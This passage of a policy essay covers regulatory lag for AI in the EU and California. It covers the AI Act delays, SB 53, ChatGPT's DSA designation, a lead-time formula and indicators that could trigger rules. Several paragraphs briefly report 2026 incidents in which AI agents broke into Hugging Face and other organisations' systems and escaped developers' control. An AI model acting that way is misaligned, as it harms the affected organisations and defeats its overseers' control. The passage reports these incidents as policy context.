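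A visible incident can also speed up new law. The EU has since banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Commission opened its investigation of X. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the ban, cites the widespread use of "nudification" apps as the reason for urgency.

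The scandal alone would probably not have produced a ban in eleven months. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council then used it to add the ban to the Act's existing list of prohibited practices. The ban covers systems designed to make such images, and systems that foreseeably make them because the provider has no reasonable safeguards. It can apply without new technical standards or a new authority.

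The number of firms a rule covers also matters. SB 53 applies to a handful of well-known developers, few enough for a state to meet with all of them. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also fall on relatively few companies, and the Commission's AI Office alone enforces them. Those duties started on the original date, in August 2025. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Those duties cover a very large number of firms and depend on national authorities in 27 countries.

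The two sets of duties also differ in how firms can show that they comply, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of firms. Makers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice that the Commission helped to organise, while firms with high-risk systems were waiting for formal standards.

Legislators usually have to give something up to pass a law quickly. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, dropping safety and liability provisions. Those were the contested parts, so dropping them probably helped the bill pass in nine months. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, a year later, the narrower law did not cover the first hacks by AI agents acting outside their developers' control.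 Wiener called that a mistake.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the Omnibus they will start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. If the EU keeps to the new dates, the AI Act will take full effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed it.

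Late standards caused much of the delay. A firm that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without one, each firm has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy or human oversight is. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

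National governments were late as well. Each had to name its authorities and a single contact point by 2 August 2025. Marcelin (2026) reports in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. Some governments may have chosen an authority without getting it listed, but firms there would still have struggled to find out whom to ask.

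These jobs depend on one another. A testing body needs a standard to check systems against, and a government needs an authority in place before it can approve testing bodies. In 2024, legislators set the start date before anyone knew how long the technical work would take. Starting the countdown only once the standards were ready would have avoided the missed deadline, but it would also have given firms that dislike the rules and help write the standards a reason to work slowly.

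The EU took about eight months to delay its high-risk AI duties, compared with 39 to enact them. The European Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The text entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. The delay was quicker partly because there was a hard deadline and because postponing duties creates no new work for firms or authorities.

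Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the rules for high-risk systems demand too much. If so, the extra months will not help unless the EU uses them to change the rules. People who want strong rules worry instead that firms will build AI into hiring and lending before the duties apply and then object to the cost of changing their systems, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

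### A rule in force and a rule that somebody enforces

The rule lag ends when a duty binds, but a firm may feel little pressure until an authority can punish it. The AI Act's bans applied from February 2025, but enforcement began 18 months later, in August 2026. Providers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine them until August 2026.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose AI its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU took 32 months from ChatGPT's release to impose a duty on these providers, and nearly 45 months to first formally use its new powers.

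The European Commission says that during the year in between, the AI Office held technical talks with providers about how they assess and reduce risks, and that it still prefers such talks to its other tools. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's approach in that year as very cooperative. A company that expects fines next year may well write its safety documents this year, so a rule may change what companies do before anyone is fined. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the talks changed, though.

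Regulators also need staff to use their powers. The AI Office can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk and issue fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to ask for more. Other regulators have taken a long time to use new powers. Britain's Treasury, for example, named the first critical suppliers to its financial system three years after Parliament created the power to do so.

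California is at an earlier stage. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but a year after its passage the state is still settling how to apply it (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). The law could lead to detailed checks on what developers publish, or to little more than a collection of safety documents.

Hacking incidents in summer 2026 tested both systems. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and Anthropic's models also entered outside organisations' systems. By October the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing.

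In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to go further, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

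California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, moved faster, although SB 53 did not cover the hack. He announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The lawsuit came about three months after Bonta announced the investigation, a quarter of the time SB 53 took to go from introduction to a binding duty. A judge has yet to rule, and until then OpenAI is under no new obligation.

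## How much lead time regulators have

California's SB 53 took about a year to get from a bill to its first binding duty, and the EU's AI Act took 3.8 years. Whether either pace is fast enough depends on how soon firms come to depend on AI. Regulators' lead time is the part of the governance window that remains after they finish the rule:

lead time = years until a chosen level of dependence − years of rule-making still to come − years of implementation still to come

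A positive result means the rule becomes binding before firms reach that level, and a negative result means it becomes binding after. The formula leaves out the recognition stage because a government that has started work on a rule has already finished it. Where a government has not started, recognition also uses up lead time, and it was the longest stage for both cars and social media.

### A worked example

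Nobody publishes a measure of the whole economy's dependence on AI. The closest substitute is the share of large American companies that Yu and colleagues judged to have built AI deeply into their business. Outside technology and finance, that share rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises by the same amount, b, every year. The two figures give

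b = [ln(5.7 / 94.3) − ln(1 / 99)] / 3 ≈ 0.6

At that speed, the share reaches 25% about 2.9 years after the 2025 figure and 50% after about 4.7 years. If work on a law had started at the time of the 2025 figure, it would have finished 1.9 years before the 25% mark if it took one year, and 0.9 years after the mark if it took 3.8 years.

Part of that time has already passed, because the 2025 annual reports describe most companies as they were around the end of that year, eleven months ago. The 25% mark is now 1.9 years away. A law started today would be finished 0.9 years before then if it takes one year, and 1.9 years after if it takes 3.8 years.

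Congress rarely works as fast as California did. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found that several federal AI measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment. One, an uncontroversial provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service, took 664 days. A bill proposed today that took that long would pass about six weeks before the 25% mark, leaving firms almost no time to comply.

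The table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are in years from December 2026, and a negative lead time means the law is late.

| Assumption | Speed (b) | Time to 25% | Lead time, one-year law | Lead time, 3.8-year law | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100%, growth as in 2022–2025 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 3.8 |
| Twice that speed | 1.19 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.3 | 1.4 |
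| Growth as in 2021–2025 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Growth as in 2024–2025 | 0.25 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| Ceiling of 50% | 0.61 | 2.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | Never |
| Ceiling of 30% | 0.64 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | Never |
| Counting companies that score 4 as well as 5 | 0.62 | Already passed | −1.1 | −3.9 | 1.7 |

The starting year affects the estimate more than the ceiling does. The share was 1.5% in 2021 and fell to 1% in 2022, so measuring from 2021 cuts the speed almost in half and doubles the time to reach 25%. The 1% represents about four companies, and the scores of individual companies are unreliable. If agents start doing much of the integration work themselves, the second row is more realistic, and even a law that takes one year would be late.

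The last row also counts companies that run AI in full operation without making it central to their strategy. If a company at that stage would already struggle without AI, the 25% mark probably passed this autumn.

These figures cover only large listed companies. Smaller firms mostly use AI less, so the economy will probably reach each mark later. But a small firm can become dependent on AI through its suppliers' software without integrating any itself. The figures also exclude technology companies, which are far ahead, and financial companies, whose share fell from 9.4% to 3.8% in a year. A curve fitted to those two points would project AI use at banks and insurers falling toward zero.

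The 25% mark is arbitrary. If one provider served 45% of the companies counted when the group reached that mark, an outage at that provider would hit about 11% of all companies in the group at once. Whether that would be a crisis depends on which companies they were and whether they had a fallback.

### Harms that do not wait for firms

Harms to individual users begin on the day a company releases a product. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one in 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users, it would harm 12,000 people, whether or not any firm had reorganised around AI. The number of users directly measures exposure to this kind of harm, so the record uptake of chatbots is a good reason for urgency.

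The EU's Digital Services Act already ties regulation to uptake, putting its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT met that threshold as a search engine, and the Commission designated it on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors, users' mental wellbeing and elections.

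January 2027 is just over four years after ChatGPT's release. The delay was that long even though the law already existed and the threshold is a simple count of users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of ChatGPT search users in the EU at 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold. Three years earlier, they had set out ways to bring ChatGPT under the law. Some of the delay came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT, since the law covers platforms and search engines but does not mention chatbots.

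Most people use ChatGPT to chat, which does not necessarily involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right, though they argue that the law's reference to a service's "related systems" could cover it. The answer matters for users such as a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night but never asks it to search for anything.

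Harms that follow from what a model can do hardly depend on how widely the model has been adopted. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026 did not need millions of users. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, also make this exception. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption.

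Slow diffusion can make these harms worse, because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to test a patch for its old records system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

For such harms, the lead-time formula counts the time until a model can do the damage, and for some cyberattacks models already can. Sarma and colleagues conclude that security rules should apply before a model is deployed, respond to what it has been shown to do, and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Regulators would therefore need access to unreleased models and staff who can test them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years.

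Lead time also differs between sectors, because some already have rules to build on. Hung and colleagues used an AI model to classify 684 federal documents on AI, including bills that never passed, and compared the results with the judgments of 272 experts. The experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks in the study. Yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad area of risk mentioned finance, and only 36 of the 93 documents that mentioned it described specific controls in any detail. There was a similar gap in health care.

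The gap is smaller than it looks, because the study left out general laws that do not mention AI. Banks and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated organisations in America, and their supervisors can often apply existing powers within months. Lead time is probably shortest in sectors that depend heavily on AI and have no such supervisor, as with the plumbing parts wholesaler.

### The case for legislating early

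A rule is easiest to follow before firms have built anything that conflicts with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument from the history of the internet, where early design choices shaped security problems for decades. It warns that the chance to set effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". It also argues that AI is still regulated while legislators wait, because courts apply older laws, as they did when the government prosecuted Robert Morris for releasing a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a current example.

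Supporters of early action also argue that preparing too late is a worse mistake than preparing too early. As Sarma and colleagues set out the argument, if very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas if it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared early will have built testing laboratories and hired experts somewhat too soon.

The same authors reply that premature rules do harm that is hard to see, such as creating compliance work that only large companies can afford or discouraging research. And because every precaution looks cheap next to a catastrophe, the argument for precaution can justify almost any amount of spending. This reply is stronger against restrictions than against laboratories and experts, which are useful on any timeline.

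Early rules can also target the wrong thing. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power during inference, when the model answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the threshold ignores inference, so it misses a class of highly capable systems. A legislature that writes a number into law early needs a quick way to change it.

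### The case for preparing first

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and to respond to catastrophic risks mainly by building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make matters worse. They think governments will have time to see most economic harms coming, so spending money on good data now will improve later rules.

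Their 2026 article answers a critic who thinks the government should plan for an abnormal technology because AI is less predictable than earlier technologies, with some risks unknown even to its developers. But resilience is also a sensible response to unknown risks. A bank that can process payments without AI is protected whether the model fails because of a bug, an attack or a bankruptcy.

The weakness of this position is that firms will not pay for resilience that mainly protects others, so someone has to require it. The cheapest time to require it may have passed for companies already running AI in full operation. Rules on fallbacks and supplier lists therefore belong among the early measures, even for people who otherwise prefer to wait.

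### Rules that wait for a number

A legislature can also pass a law today that takes effect only when an indicator crosses a set level. Finishing the rule-making in advance removes the least predictable part of the delay.

AI companies have proposed tying policy to thresholds mainly for job losses. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes defined thresholds. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would prepare, for example by giving people investment accounts. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and retraining, and Anthropic would support rules on how fast firms displace workers. If unemployment passed historical peaks, the government would need new taxes and lasting income support. Both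 companies have a commercial interest in strict rules coming later.

Since 1970, America's Extended Benefits programme has automatically lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. But Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, those extensions compared well with the automatic triggers that reformers usually propose.

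Unemployment is a good trigger for unemployment insurance, since people who lose their jobs need support whether AI or a banking crisis is the cause, but a poor one for a rule that slows the use of AI, because an ordinary recession could set it off. Some measures have to start before any trigger is met. The investment accounts only help if they have had years to grow, and Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and portable benefits also take years to build.

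Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people will dispute what they mean once AI reaches them. They prefer triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own. If the pace METR has measured continues, models will complete tasks that take people two working weeks with a 50% success rate by about the middle of 2027.

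But no law attached any consequence to those examinations and tests. The Digital Services Act did attach consequences to reaching 45 million users, and ChatGPT slowly came under it. A trigger seems to work when someone can count the thing it measures and the law specifies both the authority and the consequence.

The wording of the threshold decides much of this. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) compares three laws that define serious incidents:

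- The AI Act includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A developer would first have to work out what every such obligation requires and how a breach would show up in its data.
- SB 53 sets clear numbers, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but these miss a breach that harms 10,000 users less severely.
- The EU's rules for financial firms use several moderate limits, including 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, an interruption of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

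The financial rules are the best model for dependence because they measure disruption to customers. An outage like OpenAI's in December 2024, which lasted more than four hours, would fall short of the 24-hour threshold but could still count if it affected enough of a bank's clients.

Politics limits this approach as well. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) describes many of OpenAI's ideas as politically implausible unless disruption is severe enough to scramble American political coalitions. If that is right, Congress will not be willing to pass the trigger until roughly when it would have taken effect. Smaller steps may be easier. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* identifies risks in both wasting money on job losses that never come and leaving workers without support. It recommends better measurement and programmes that can grow with the observed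 effects.

### Which indicators could serve

| Indicator | Who publishes or collects it | Risk it tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in the EU | The companies themselves | Harm to individual users | May count search and leave out chat |
| Share of firms using AI | Census Bureau, every two weeks | Spread among firms | Counts very slight use |
| Share of large companies with deep integration | Yu and colleagues | Firms' dependence | Large listed companies only |
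| AI spending per employee | Ramp | Firms' dependence | Its customers are not typical firms |
| Suppliers that many banks share | EU financial supervisors, from contract registers | Systemic dependence | Finance only |
| Length of task a model can complete | METR | Dangerous capabilities | Test tasks are tidier than real work |
| Unemployment rate | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, monthly | Job losses | Does not show the cause |

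The indicators for users, capabilities and jobs are good enough to use now. The indicators for dependence are the weakest, though a trigger would be most useful there. No public series shows how many critical functions across the economy rely on a single provider, or how long firms would need to switch.

Legislators also have to set the trigger low if the indicator is slow. Suppose they want a duty to take effect by the time 25% of large companies have integrated AI deeply, and firms need a year to comply. The scores for 2025 came out during 2026, so waiting for the data adds up to another year. At a speed of 0.6, the share is about 9% two years before it reaches 25%, so that has to be the trigger. On the same curve, the share is already a little above 9% today. With figures as prompt as the Census Bureau's, the trigger could be about 16%, which the curve reaches in roughly a year.

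Firms may also change what they report to stay below a threshold. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on AI in robots, lists this among the dangers and calls for thresholds that regulators can revise. It also suggests recording how long reports of a problem take to reach regulators and how long regulators take to respond. The EU could have published such figures for the AI Act's technical standards, which missed their first deadline more than a year before the high-risk duties were due to start.
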